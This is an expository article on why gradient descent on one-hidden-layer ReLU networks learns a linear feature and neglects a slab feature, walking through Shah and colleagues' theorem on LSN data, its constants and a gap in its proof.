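# Why gradient descent on one-hidden-layer ReLU networks can learn one feature and ignore the rest

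## What does it mean for a network to ignore a useful feature?

A neural network classifier is a function with adjustable numbers called weights. It takes a list of numbers as input and returns a score whose sign is a guess at one of two labels. Training adjusts the weights until the guesses agree with a set of labelled examples. Often, more than one feature of the inputs is enough to fit the examples. White swans differ from brown bears in both colour and shape, so a classifier that uses only colour can tell them apart, but it would mistake a polar bear for a swan.

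Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, use the swans and bears to introduce simplicity bias, the tendency of standard training methods to produce classifiers that rely on simple patterns. They found an extreme form of it on artificial data, where their networks used the simplest pattern and did not respond to others, although any one of these would have been enough to determine the label. They also proved that this happens, with high probability, in a network with one hidden layer on one particular kind of data. That network is small enough to follow each weight through training.

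### The network and its training

Let the input x have d coordinates x₁, …, x_d, and let the label y be +1 or −1. A one-hidden-layer ReLU network computes

f(x) = Σ v_j · ReLU(w_j · x), summed over j = 1, …, k,

where ReLU(z) is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Each of the k terms is a hidden unit, with a vector of input weights w_j and a single output weight v_j. The predicted label is the sign of f(x).

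A unit's gate is open on an input when w_j · x is positive, and closed otherwise. A unit with an open gate adds v_j(w_j · x) to the output, which is linear in x, and a unit with a closed gate adds nothing. The network is therefore nonlinear only because gates can open or close when the input changes. The network above has no biases, which are constants added inside the ReLU, so f(0) = 0 whatever the weights. Multiplying every weight by a positive number α multiplies the output by α² and doesn't change any of the predictions.

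Training needs a measure of error, the loss. The quantity y f(x) is positive when the prediction is right, and it grows with the size of the score. The hinge loss is max(0, 1 − y f(x)): an example with y f(x) = 0.4 has loss 0.6, and an example with y f(x) above 1 has none. Its gradient with respect to w_j, the direction of steepest increase, is

−y v_j x if the gate is open and y f(x) < 1, and 0 otherwise.

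An example can thus move a unit only when the unit's gate is open and y f(x) is below 1. (At exactly y f(x) = 1 the loss has a corner, and the gradient there is set by convention.) The logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y f(x))), has no such cut-off. Its gradient is still zero when the gate is closed, but when the gate is open it is −y v_j x times the factor 1/(1 + exp(y f(x))). This factor is one half when y f(x) = 0 and about 0.007 when y f(x) = 5, and it never reaches zero.

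Gradient descent starts from random weights and repeatedly subtracts η times the gradient of the average loss, where η is the step size. Mini-batch gradient descent averages the loss over a batch of examples at each step instead of the whole training set. In Shah and colleagues' proof, every step uses a fresh batch, so no example appears twice. Gradient flow is the limit of gradient descent as η goes to zero, in which the weights move along a continuous curve. Vardi (2022) notes in the survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* that many theorems concern gradient flow because it is often easier to analyse.

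When a network has many more weights than the task needs, many settings of the weights fit the training data equally well. Implicit bias is the tendency of a training procedure to reach some of these solutions rather than others. Most researchers who study implicit bias hope to explain why trained networks do well on new data. Shah and colleagues study a less welcome effect of this bias.

### Features and their simplicity

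"Feature" is used loosely in machine learning. Shah and colleagues make it precise by building data in which each coordinate (or, in their image experiments, each block of pixels) carries a known kind of information about the label. In a linear block, positive examples lie between 0.1 and 1 and negative examples between −1 and −0.1, so a threshold at zero recovers the label. A noisy linear block is the same except that a fraction p of the examples fall between −0.1 and 0.1 whatever their label. No rule can do better than chance on that fraction, so the best accuracy is 1 − p/2, or 95% when p is 0.1.

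A k-slab block arranges the two classes in k separate intervals that alternate along the line. The smallest interesting case is the 3-slab, a band of negatives around zero with a band of positives on either side. With Shah and colleagues' default settings, the negatives lie within about 0.27 of zero and the positives lie about 0.47 to 1 away from it. For their theorem, they shrink each band to a point, with positives at +1 or −1 with equal probability and negatives at 0. The best single threshold, such as a cut at ½, classifies three quarters of these examples correctly but gets the positives at −1 wrong. The coordinate determines the label completely but has no linear correlation with it, because the coordinate averages zero in both classes.

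The simplicity of a block is then the smallest number of linear pieces a piecewise linear classifier needs to reach the best possible accuracy using that block alone. The linear block needs one piece. The 3-slab needs two, as in the V-shaped function |x| − ½, and a k-slab needs k − 1. A noisy linear block also needs one piece, since the measure depends on the shape of the best rule, not its accuracy.

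Piece count is one of several measures of simplicity. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) lists frequency, sensitivity, regions and geometry among the "inequivalent notions of simplicity" in use, and *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) treats a solution as simple if a network can express it with few hidden units. The piece count is exact and easy to check for one-dimensional blocks, but nobody knows how to compute it for photographs, so the claim that colour is simpler than shape rests on intuition.

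The theorem concerns a distribution that Shah and colleagues call LSN, for linear, slab and noise. The first coordinate equals the label, x₁ = y. The second is the three-point slab, and the remaining d − 2 are independent Gaussian noise, with no information about the label. Either of the first two coordinates alone is enough to classify every example correctly.

### A test for neglect, with four examples

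One can test whether a trained network uses a set S of coordinates by destroying the information in them and measuring the change in accuracy. Shah and colleagues keep each test example's label and other coordinates, but replace the coordinates in S with values drawn independently from their distribution over the whole data. This removes the relationship between S and the rest of the example while keeping the values of S typical. The network's accuracy on this data is called the S-randomised accuracy. If it falls to 50% with two equally common classes, the network's predictions depended critically on S. If accuracy does not change, the network did not need S for its predictions.

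LSN data without the noise coordinates are simple enough to do this by hand. We use four equally likely examples: (1, 1) and (1, −1) with label +1, and (−1, 0) twice with label −1. We consider three networks.

- Network A is ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₁), which equals x₁.
- Network B is ReLU(2x₂) + ReLU(−2x₂) − ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₁), which equals 2|x₂| − |x₁|.
- Network C is the blend 0.6A + 0.4B, again a network with one hidden layer.

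A, B and C all output +1 on the positive examples and −1 on the negative ones. All three have zero hinge loss and the same logistic loss, so neither loss favors ending at A over ending at B or C.

Suppose x₂ is replaced by a random value that is 1 or −1 with probability 1/4 each and 0 with probability 1/2. Network A's output does not change, since it does not depend on x₂. Network B outputs +1 or −1 with equal probability, whatever the label. Network C outputs 0.6 + 0.4 = 1 or 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 with equal probability for a positive example, and −1 or −0.2 for a negative one, so all its predictions are still correct.

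| Network | Accuracy, data intact | Accuracy, x₂ randomised | Accuracy, x₁ randomised | Outputs, x₂ randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 100% | 50% | unchanged |
| B | 100% | 50% | 100% | unrelated to the label |
| C | 100% | 100% | 50% | shrink to a fifth on half the examples |

Accuracy alone does not distinguish A from C, even though C makes some use of the slab coordinate. This is why Shah and colleagues also compare the networks' outputs before and after randomisation, and measure how well those outputs rank positives above negatives. They conclude that a network is invariant to a set of coordinates only when randomising the set leaves the accuracy, the ranking and the distribution of outputs essentially unchanged. Network A meets this standard for x₂, but C does not.

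Network B has sizeable weights on x₁, but randomising x₁ changes nothing, because |x₁| is 1 for both labels and serves only as a constant. A large weight on a coordinate therefore does not mean that the network uses that coordinate to tell the classes apart, although a weight near zero on a coordinate of ordinary size does mean that the unit hardly responds to it.

### When features are not coordinates

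Outside such constructed data, a useful pattern need not line up with any one coordinate. Shah and colleagues themselves apply a random rotation to their synthetic data by default, after which every raw coordinate mixes all the features. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, give a definition that survives rotation. Let P be the projection of the input onto a subspace of dimension k, and P⊥ the projection onto everything perpendicular to it. A model f has what they call low-dimensional simplicity bias if some P satisfies three conditions:

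1. The dimension k is much smaller than d.
2. For two examples x and x′ from the data, the output on the mixture Px + P⊥x′ is approximately f(x).
3. A second model, trained independently on P⊥x alone, reaches high accuracy.

The mixture in the second condition is the randomisation test applied to a subspace instead of a set of coordinates. Morwani and colleagues report the accuracy on mixtures and the relative change in the output, ‖f(Px + P⊥x′) − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖. They try the definition on image data that a large pretrained network has turned into 2,048 numbers per picture, where nobody can name the features in advance. In some runs they take P from the leading directions of the trained first-layer weights. In others the weights have no low-rank structure, so they search for P by a separate optimisation with the trained network held fixed.

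The third condition distinguishes neglecting a useful feature from ignoring an uninformative one. A network that ignores the Gaussian noise coordinates of LSN data is also invariant to them, but those coordinates contain nothing to learn. If x₁ were the only informative coordinate, any good classifier would meet the first two conditions. Network A neglects x₂ because another model could classify perfectly from x₂ alone. That model would need biases, which Morwani and colleagues' networks have. Without biases, a network whose only input is x₂ must output 0 at x₂ = 0, where all the negative examples are. Network B avoids this problem by using |x₁| as its constant.

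Shah and colleagues removed the simplest coordinate from their synthetic data and kept the sample size unchanged. The same kinds of network then learned the complex coordinates and reached 100% accuracy, so neither the architecture nor a shortage of data had prevented them from learning those coordinates before.

The definition sets no thresholds for "approximately", "high" and "much smaller", so neglect comes in degrees, and network C would count as a mild case or none depending on where one draws the line. On LSN data, network A loses no accuracy by ignoring the slab coordinate. Ignoring it reduces accuracy when something disturbs x₁ at test time, or when x₁ was a noisy predictor from the start and the slab coordinate would have been a better one.

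### Ignored, or not learned yet

A randomisation test measures a network at one point in its training. Zhang and colleagues write that networks trained by gradient descent "often learn solutions of increasing complexity over time", so a feature missing at step 100 may be present at step 1,000.

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, trained networks of ten hidden units with the logistic loss on inputs of dimension 100. The label depended on whether two ±1 coordinates agreed, which no linear rule can capture, and a third coordinate matched the label most of the time. The networks learned the third coordinate first. When it was made less reliable, several units learned the two-coordinate pattern at around step 500. The network would have appeared to ignore that pattern if tested well before then, but not if tested at the end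 of training.

A claim that a network ignores a feature therefore needs to include a time, since ignoring the feature after T steps is a much weaker claim than ignoring it forever. Whether the network can still learn the feature later depends partly on the loss. With the hinge loss, the gradient is exactly zero once y f(x) exceeds 1 on every training example, so the weights stop changing and the network never learns the features it still ignores. With the logistic loss, some gradient always remains, so the weights can keep changing.

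### Two margins

Much of the theory describes trained networks by their margins, but *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) warns that the literature uses "margin" for several different quantities. LaBonte and Muthukumar, for example, use it for y f(x) itself. Two other meanings need separate names.

The input margin of an example is its distance from the decision boundary, which is the length of the smallest change to the input that changes the predicted label. The input margin of a data set is the smallest margin among its examples. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) measures robustness this way, by the size of the perturbation needed to flip the sign of the output.

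The parameter-norm margin is the smallest value of y f(x) over the training data after dividing the vector θ of all the weights by its length ‖θ‖. Maximising this margin is equivalent to finding the θ of smallest length for which y f(x) is at least 1 on every training example (Gronich and Vardi, 2026, *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*).

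## What exactly does the central theorem prove?

Shah and colleagues prove that, on LSN data of very high dimension, gradient descent brings a one-hidden-layer network close to network A from the four-example illustration, whose output is x₁. Their theorem gives the size of every hidden unit's weights after a short training run. With the constants written out, no data set anyone could collect meets the theorem's conditions.

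### The statement

To draw one LSN example, pick a label y and a sign ε independently, each +1 or −1 with probability ½. Then set

x₁ = y,  x₂ = ((y + 1)/2) ε,

and draw x₃, …, x_d independently from the standard normal distribution. The factor (y + 1)/2 equals 1 for positive examples and 0 for negative ones, so it produces the three-point slab.

Write w_ij for the weight of hidden unit j on coordinate i. Below, O(z) means at most a constant times z, Ω(z) means at least a constant times z, poly(d) is some power of d, and logarithms are natural. The theorem has these hypotheses:

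- Each output weight v_j is +1/√k or −1/√k with equal probability. Training leaves it alone and changes only the input weights.
- Each w_ij starts as an independent normal draw with mean 0 and variance 1/(dk log⁴ d).
- The training set contains m independent LSN examples, with m between cd² and d^α/c for some α > 2 and a constant c.
- The loss is the hinge loss, and the step size η is Ω(1/√(log d)).
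- Every step uses a fresh batch containing a constant fraction of the m examples.
- The dimension d is Ω(√k log k), which limits the number of hidden units.

Then, after O(1) steps and with probability at least 1 − 1/poly(d), the test error is at most 1/poly(d) and every hidden unit j satisfies

|w_1j| = (2/√k)(1 − C/√(log d)) + O(1/(√(dk) log d)),

|w_2j| = O(1/(√(dk) log d)),

‖(w_3j, …, w_dj)‖ = O(1/(√k log d)),

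where C is another constant. The first line concerns the linear coordinate, the second the slab coordinate, and the third the length of the vector of weights on all the noise coordinates.

The proof also shows that w_1j has the same sign as v_j. Half of the units therefore have a weight of about 2/√k on x₁ and an output weight of 1/√k, and the other half have the negatives of both. If one drops the small weights, the network computes

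(k/2)(1/√k) ReLU(2x₁/√k) − (k/2)(1/√k) ReLU(−2x₁/√k) = ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₁) = x₁,

which is network A.

That sum needs equal numbers of positive and negative output weights. The signs are random in the theorem, but the proof assumes an exact split "for simplicity". This assumption matters because, with probability 2^−k, every output weight is positive and the network can never produce a negative score. For a fixed k, this probability does not shrink as d grows, so it is safest to treat the balanced split as a hypothesis of the theorem.

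### The sizes in numbers

We can compare the formulas at d = 10,000 and k = 100, with C set to 0 and all the hidden constants set to 1.

| Quantity | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Size of each output weight | 1/√k | 0.1 |
| Initial standard deviation of each input weight | 1/(√(dk) log² d) | 0.000012 |
| Training examples | d² | 100 million |
| Smallest step size | 1/√(log d) | 0.33 |
| Steps at that size | 4/η | about 12 |
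| Final weight on the linear coordinate | 2/√k | 0.2 |
| Bound on the slab weight | 1/(√(dk) log d) | 0.00011 |
| Bound on the length of the noise weights | 1/(√k log d) | 0.011 |

The linear weight is about 1,800 times the bound on the slab weight. Inside a hidden unit, x₁ contributes 0.2 in absolute value to w_j · x, and the noise coordinates together typically contribute about 0.011. The slab coordinate x₂ contributes at most 0.00011, about a hundredth of the typical noise contribution. Switching x₂ from 1 to −1 changes the network's output by at most about 0.002, while the output is close to 1 or −1. A network like this would pass the randomisation test for invariance to x₂ in accuracy, ranking and outputs.

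Shah and colleagues remark that the slab weights "do not change much from their initial value". The bound is slightly weaker than that. It limits the weights to log d times the initial standard deviation, about nine times in this example, so they can grow somewhat, but not to anywhere near the size of the linear weight.

### What the hypotheses do, and what they leave out

The small initial weights keep every score near zero at the start, so y f(x) is below 1 on every example and every example can contribute to the gradient. Each step then raises y f(x) by about η/4 on every example, so it reaches 1 after about 4/η steps. This is the theorem's "O(1) steps", which is constant when η is fixed. At the smallest step size the theorem allows, the number of steps grows like √(log d).

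The lower limit on η is needed because a single step has to make the linear weight large enough to determine whether the gate is open on each example, whatever the noise coordinates are. The theorem therefore does not cover gradient flow, where η goes to zero.

The theorem sets both a lower and an upper limit on the sample size. The lower limit, about d² examples, keeps the average gradient over a batch close to its expected value, which the proof can compute. The upper limit is needed because the proof requires y f(x) < 1 on every example of every batch at once, and a larger batch contains more extreme values of the noise. The upper limit can be any power of d, but a higher power makes the constants worse.

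Fresh batches keep the examples at each step independent of the current weights. They also make test error easy to bound, because a batch not yet used in training can serve as a test set. A NeurIPS reviewer complained that the draft by Shah and colleagues did not clearly demonstrate this bound. The published proof derives it from a lemma about fresh examples. The lemma gives a failure probability of order 1/d³, which the proof then states as 1/d⁶, but either is enough for 1/poly(d).

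The theorem leaves out several ordinary features of training. The output weights are fixed. This does not reduce what the network can express, provided it has twice as many units, because one can scale a unit's input weights instead of its output weight. Fixing the output weights can still change the path that training takes. The network has no biases. Training makes one pass over the data, so the network has no opportunity to memorise examples. The run ends just before the hinge loss reaches zero, at the last step where y f(x) is guaranteed to be below 1 for every example. The theorem does not cover the remaining steps, when some examples have dropped out of the gradient and others have not.

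### The constants

The main lemma in the appendix starts from weights with variance 1/(dk log² d), whereas the theorem has log⁴ d. The log² d is almost certainly a misprint, because the first step of the lemma's proof requires all 2k initial weights on the linear and slab coordinates to be smaller than 2/(√(dk) log d). With log² d, this limit is only two standard deviations, and at d = 10,000 and k = 100, the chance that 200 normal draws all fall within it is about 1 in 11,000. With log⁴ d, the limit is 2 log d standard deviations, or about 18 here, and the step works.

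A more serious matter is how large d has to be. The lemma assumes

d ≥ exp((8c_n/η)²), where c_n = 5√α · c₀(1 + η/4)^t and c₀ = 2.

Since α exceeds 2, c_n is more than 14.1 even at t = 0. At η = 1 the exponent is (8 × 14.1)², or about 12,800, and e^12,800 has more than 5,500 digits. By the third step, the last one the lemma covers at η = 1, c_n has grown enough to raise the exponent to about 48,800. Increasing η helps only a little. The proof allows at most 4/η steps, so η must be below 4, and even with η close to 4, d has to exceed e^800.

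The NeurIPS meta-reviewer noticed this condition in the draft of Shah and colleagues' paper. Using a rounder constant, the reviewer calculated the exponent as (8 × 10)², called the assumption "extremely strong" and asked why the main text did not mention it. The published theorem includes the condition, but in a form that is hard to recognise. It requires η to be Ω(1/√(log d)), which is the condition rearranged as η ≥ 8c_n/√(log d), with a constant of at least 113 hidden inside the Ω.

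The values in the table therefore illustrate the formulas and are not the theorem's predictions for d = 10,000. The constant C in the linear weight is c_n in the proof, and at d = 10,000 the factor 1 − c_n/√(log d) would be negative. Even at the smallest d the lemma allows, the factor is 7/8, so the weight approaches 2/√k extremely slowly.

Constants in proofs of this kind are usually far from the best possible, so a huge threshold is not evidence that the behaviour itself needs a huge d. In Shah and colleagues' experiments with d = 2 (one linear coordinate and one 7-slab coordinate), networks with 100 hidden units still relied on the linear coordinate alone. That finding is experimental, whereas the theorem establishes how the weights scale in the limit of large d and gives no guarantee at any dimension used in practice.

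The width of the network, k, raises a similar problem. The theorem's condition on d allows k to be as large as roughly d²/log² d, and Shah and colleagues remark that the result holds for overparameterised networks. The lemma has a stricter condition, √(d/log³ d) > 24√k/(c₀c), which amounts to k < c²d/(144 log³ d). For large d, a network that narrow has fewer input weights than there are training examples, so the printed proof does not support the remark. The gap looks repairable, because the sampling error in each unit's gradient and the bound on it both shrink like 1/√k, so more careful bookkeeping should remove most of the dependence on k. The induction also uses 1/√k ≤ 1/4, so the network needs at least 16 hidden units.

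### Could the network have used the slab coordinate at all?

A sceptic could suspect that the theorem's setup unfairly favours the other coordinate, since a network without biases cannot classify the negative examples from x₂ alone. Adding layers would not remove this limitation. *Lottery Tickets with Nonzero Biases* (2021) proves that a ReLU network of any depth with one input and no biases computes a function of the form a·ReLU(x) + b·ReLU(−x), which is 0 at x = 0.

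Network B gets the constant it needs from |x₁|, but the noise coordinates can supply one too. The average of |x_i| over many noise coordinates is nearly constant, since each |x_i| has mean √(2/π), about 0.80, and the fluctuations cancel. Consider

g(x) = 2|x₂| − (|x₃| + … + |x₂₇|)/(25 × 0.80).

The second term has mean 1 and a standard deviation of about 0.15. On negative examples, g is minus that term, which is always below zero. On positive examples, g is 2 minus that term, which is above zero unless the term exceeds 2, more than six standard deviations above its mean. Each absolute value takes two hidden units, so g needs 52, and a network with k = 100 and balanced signs has enough. This network classifies LSN data almost perfectly without using x₁.

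The architecture can therefore represent a good classifier that ignores the linear coordinate, as well as classifiers like network C that use both x₁ and x₂. Unlike the linear solution, the slab solution needs many units working together, though it would need far fewer if they had biases. The theorem doesn't settle whether training a network with biases would still neglect x₂. *Separation and Concentration in Deep Networks* (2020) shows that two-layer networks without biases are not universal approximators, but reports that they classify standard image datasets about as well as networks with biases.

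### What was known before

LSN data are linearly separable because the sign of x₁ classifies every example correctly. Brutzkus, Globerson and colleagues (2017), in *SGD Learns Over-parameterized Networks that Provably Generalize on Linearly Separable Data*, had already studied one-hidden-layer networks on any linearly separable data, also with the hinge loss and fixed output weights. They assume inputs of length at most 1 and a vector w* with y(w* · x) ≥ 1 on every example, so a long w* means a small gap between the classes. They train by gradient descent on one example at a time and can reuse examples. Their main results are for the leaky ReLU, which outputs z when z is positive and αz otherwise, where α is a slope between 0 and 1 (not the exponent α above).

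They prove that training reaches zero loss after at most

M = ‖w*‖²/α² + O(‖w*‖²/min{η, √η})

updates that change the weights, however many hidden units there are. The argument adapts the classical convergence proof for the perceptron, a linear classifier that learns from its mistakes. The bound on test error follows from the bound on updates. Given the starting weights, the final network depends only on the examples that caused an update, so if these are few, the rest of the training set acts as a test set that the network has passed. The resulting error is of order M log n / n for n training examples. Brutzkus and colleagues also show that large networks have other zero-loss solutions with arbitrarily bad test error, so the bound reflects a real preference of the training procedure.

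But different classifiers can all have low test error, as in the case of networks A, B and C. Shah and colleagues' theorem goes further by giving the weights themselves, but it applies only to a single artificial distribution rather than to all linearly separable data.

Shah and colleagues write that Brutzkus and colleagues "also guarantee convergence of test error" on LSN data. This overstates the result for the plain ReLU network in Shah and colleagues' own theorem, because the bound M grows without limit as the slope α goes to zero. Brutzkus and colleagues also show that, with plain ReLUs, every finite linearly separable data set has a local minimum with loss above ½. At such a point, at least half of the examples have every unit's gate closed, so they contribute no gradient. Whether training gets stuck can depend on width. In Brutzkus and colleagues' example with d mutually perpendicular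 inputs, networks with fewer than about log₂ d units per sign usually get stuck, and slightly wider ones usually do not. Wang (2018), in *Learning ReLU Networks on Linearly Separable Data*, proved a guarantee for plain ReLUs on all linearly separable data, but only by adding random noise to gradient descent. Shah and colleagues do not need this noise, because on LSN data they can follow the weights from the start and show that training makes steady progress.

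Later work has asked which classifier training finds on more general data. Morwani and colleagues prove that a network can depend mainly on one linearly separable direction even when the data has any number of more complex features. *Towards Understanding Learning in Neural Networks with Linear Teachers* (Sarussi, Brutzkus and Globerson, 2021) considers leaky ReLU networks with the logistic loss. It shows that the decision boundary is nearly a straight line or plane if the units with positive output weights all have nearly the same input weights, and likewise the units with negative ones. Let w̄ and ū be the average input weights of the positive and negative groups, and let r be the largest distance between any unit's input weights and its group's average. The network then agrees with the linear classifier sign((w̄ − ū) · x) wherever |(w̄ − ū) · x| ≥ 2r‖x‖.

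Sarussi and colleagues note that this fails for plain ReLUs. If an input closes the gates of both groups, a plain ReLU network outputs 0, whereas a leaky one's output still depends on the input. Shah and colleagues' network avoids the problem because its two groups point in opposite directions along x₁, so exactly one group is open on nearly every LSN example.

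## Why does one weight grow while the other stays still?

Training starts with weights of about the same size on the linear and slab coordinates. Yet at d = 10,000, the first step of gradient descent typically moves the linear weight about 250 times further than the slab weight, and later steps hardly move the slab weight. Shah and colleagues' proof attributes this difference to how the gradient on each of a unit's weights depends on which examples open the unit's gate.

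### The gradient as an average over open gates

A hidden unit has output weight v, weight w₁ on the linear coordinate, weight w₂ on the slab coordinate, and a vector w̄ of weights on the noise coordinates. While y f(x) is below 1 on every example, the hinge gradient for w₁, w₂ and w̄ is −v times the average of y x over the batch, where examples with a closed gate count as zero. The other units do not affect this gradient, so for now we can follow each unit on its own.

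The gate is open when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w̄ · x̄ is positive, where x̄ is the noise part of the input. A weighted sum of independent normal variables is itself normal, so w̄ · x̄ behaves like ‖w̄‖Z, with Z a standard normal variable. The state of the gate therefore depends on Z and on two ratios,

a = w₁/‖w̄‖ and b = w₂/‖w̄‖.

Write Φ(z) for the probability that Z is below z. LSN data contain three kinds of example:

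| Example | Share | Chance that the gate is open | y x₁ | y x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, slab value 1 | 1/4 | Φ(a + b) | 1 | 1 |
| Positive, slab value −1 | 1/4 | Φ(a − b) | 1 | −1 |
| Negative, slab value 0 | 1/2 | 1 − Φ(a) | 1 | 0 |

Multiplying across each row and adding up gives the population gradient, which is the gradient averaged over the whole distribution instead of one batch:

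- for w₁: −(v/4)[2 + Φ(a + b) + Φ(a − b) − 2Φ(a)]
- for w₂: −(v/4)[Φ(a + b) − Φ(a − b)]

The expression for w₁ is −v times the probability that the gate is open, because y x₁ equals 1 on every example. Every open gate pushes w₁ in the direction of v.

In the expression for w₂, positive examples with slab values 1 and −1 contribute with opposite signs, so only the difference in how often they open the gate remains. When b is positive, this difference is the probability that Z falls in a window of width 2b centred on −a. For noise in this window, the gate is open if the slab value is 1 and closed if it is −1. For noise outside it, the slab value doesn't affect the gate.

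The noise weights need a separate argument. The gate opens more readily when the noise happens to point along w̄, so the average noise vector over open-gate examples also points along w̄. Positive examples push w̄ one way along this direction and negative examples push it the other way. At the start, both classes open the gate about equally often and the two pushes almost cancel. The exact population gradient is

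−(v/4)[φ(a + b) + φ(a − b) − 2φ(a)] w̄/‖w̄‖,

where φ is the height of the normal curve. For small a and b the bracket is about −0.4b², which is tiny. What does move the noise weights is sampling error, because the noise in a finite batch never averages to exactly zero. With n examples in the batch, each step adds a random vector of length about η|v|√(d/2n). If n is proportional to d², this length shrinks like 1/√d.

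The noise gradient is exactly parallel to w̄ only because the noise is Gaussian. LaBonte and Muthukumar use noise coordinates of ±1, so the gradient is only nearly parallel to w̄. They describe controlling this gradient as one of the more mathematically involved parts of their analysis.

*The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) provides a check on these formulas by computing the population gradient for a variant of LSN data in which Gaussian clusters replace the fixed values of the first two coordinates. The loss, −y f(x), has the same gradient as the hinge loss but without the cut-off at 1. Using the LSN values (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, 0) as cluster centres in the resulting expression gives the same combinations of Φ for the linear and slab weights.

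### The first step

All the input weights start with the same typical size. Since w̄ has d − 2 entries, its length is about √d times that size, and a and b are typically about 1/√d in absolute value. The gate is then open on about half of the examples of every kind.

With the gate open half the time, the linear weight moves by ηv/2. For the slab weight, the window has width 2b and sits near the centre of the normal curve, where the height is about 0.4. The probability of landing in it is therefore about 0.8b, and the slab weight moves by

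ηv × 0.8b/4 = 0.2ηvb.

The slab step is about 0.4b times the linear step, or 0.4/√d for a typical unit. This ratio is about 0.06 at d = 50 and 0.004 at d = 10,000. It does not depend on the initialisation scale, because multiplying all the initial weights by the same number leaves a and b unchanged.

In the earlier example with d = 10,000 and k = 100, a typical unit with v = 0.1 starts with w₁ and w₂ both around 0.000012 in absolute value. After one step with η = 1, w₁ is about 0.05 and w₂ is about 0.0002. The slab weight w₂ has grown to roughly eighteen times its starting size, but it started so small that it is still negligible next to the linear weight w₁.

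### Sorted gates

This unit's noise weights start with a length of about 0.0012. If we divide the 100 million training examples into four batches, the sampling error in the first step raises the length to about 0.0018. The ratio a is now 0.05/0.0018, or about 27. The noise would have to lie about 27 standard deviations from its mean to change the state of the gate, and the probability of that is below 10⁻¹⁵⁰.

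After the first step, therefore, each unit's gate is open on every example whose label has the same sign as the unit's v, and closed on all the others. Each gate is still open on half of the data, so the linear weight keeps moving by ηv/2 per step.

The slab weight barely changes. In a unit with positive v, the gate is open for slab values 1 and −1 alike, so their effects on the slab weight cancel except for a sampling error of about 0.000014 per step. In a unit with negative v, the gate is open only on negative examples, whose slab value is 0, so the slab weight does not move at all.

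We can now follow the output. After t steps, w₁ is tηv/2. On a positive example, the k/2 units with positive v are open, and each adds v × tηv/2 = tη/(2k) to the output. The total is

(k/2) × tη/(2k) = tη/4.

On a negative example, the other half of the units produce −tη/4. So y f(x) is tη/4 on both classes, apart from small fluctuations. It reaches 1 at t = 4/η, when the linear weight is 2v, or 2/√k in absolute value. The table follows the example unit through these steps.

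| Step t | y f(x) | Linear weight | Slab weight | Length of noise weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 0 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 0.0012 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.0002 | 0.0018 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.0002 | 0.0023 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.0002 | 0.0027 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.0002 | 0.0031 |

The sorting is complete after one step at d = 10,000, although the proof requires a dimension of e^12,800 at η = 1. The proof's requirement is so high because it leaves a wide margin for the noise weights.

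Sorting needs enough data, though. At d = 50 with 625 examples per batch (d² examples over four steps), sampling error makes the noise weights almost half as large as the linear weight after one step. The ratio a is only about 2.4, and just under 1% of examples still have their gates in the wrong state. With 50,000 examples per batch, a is about 7 and the sorting is again nearly perfect.

### The induction

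The table follows a typical unit, but a proof has to control every unit and every example at once. Shah and colleagues do this by induction on the number of steps. They define an error allowance,

E_t = 2(1 + η/4)^t / (√(dk) log d),

and assume that after t steps every unit satisfies

- |w₁ − tηv/2| ≤ E_t,
- |w₂| ≤ E_t,
- ‖w̄‖ ≤ √d E_t.

They then show that the same statements hold after t + 1 steps, as follows.

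1. Bound the noise. With high probability, the largest value of |Z| in the batch is at most √(8α log d), where α is the exponent that limits the sample size. This gives a bound on w̄ · x̄ for every example.
2. Read off the gates. Under the proof's condition on d, the noise and the slab weight together change w · x by at most a quarter of what a single step adds to |w₁|. From the first step onwards, the sign of v y therefore determines whether the gate is open.
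3. Compute the output. Adding up the open units gives y f(x) = tη/4, with an error of at most η/8. This is below 1 until shortly before t = 4/η, so every example still contributes to the gradient.
4. Apply the gradient formulas. Since every example contributes, the population gradients above are valid, and concentration inequalities bound the difference between them and the gradient on a fresh batch.
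5. Update the weights. The linear weight gains ηv/2, and all the errors together grow by a factor of at most 1 + η/4.

Errors can compound in the last step, but only for a limited time. Over 4/η steps, the factor (1 + η/4) compounds to less than e (about 2.72) for any step size η, so the final errors are less than three times the initial allowance.

### A gap at the start of the induction

The fifth step relies on a lemma that limits how fast the slab weight can grow. For a small slab weight, the population gradient formula gives a change per step of approximately

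(ηv/2) × w₂ × φ(a)/‖w̄‖.

The lemma (Lemma 3 in the appendix) gives the bound φ(a)/‖w̄‖ ≤ 1. This holds once the gates are sorted, because φ(a) is then vanishingly small, but it fails at t = 0, where φ(a) is about 0.4 and ‖w̄‖ is tiny. In the example, the ratio at t = 0 is 0.4/0.0012, or about 340.

The mistake is in a lower bound on the linear weight. According to the proof, |w₁| exceeds |w₂| by at least |t − ½|η|v|/2, which is at least η|v|/4. This is correct at t = 1. At t = 0, |t − ½| is also ½, so the bound is again η|v|/4, which is 0.025 in the example. But the linear weight has not moved yet and is only about 0.00001.

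The lemma therefore cannot cover the first step, so one has to calculate that step directly, as above. Shah and colleagues' proof does not include this calculation, which changes one line of their theorem. After one step, a typical slab weight is 0.2η/√(dk) in absolute value, whereas the theorem's bound is O(1/(√(dk) log d)), which is too small by a factor of order η log d. At η = 1 and the smallest dimension the proof allows, where log d is about 12,800, a typical slab weight after the first step is about 1,000 times larger than E₁.

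The rest of the argument survives. Among k units, the largest value of |b| is of order √(log k)/√d, and k is at most a power of d, so the corrected bound for every unit is

|w₂| = O(η√(log d)/√(dk)).

This is still far smaller than the linear weight after one step, so the gates sort as before, and the lemma holds from t = 1 onwards. The theorem's statements about the linear weight, the noise weights and the test error don't change.

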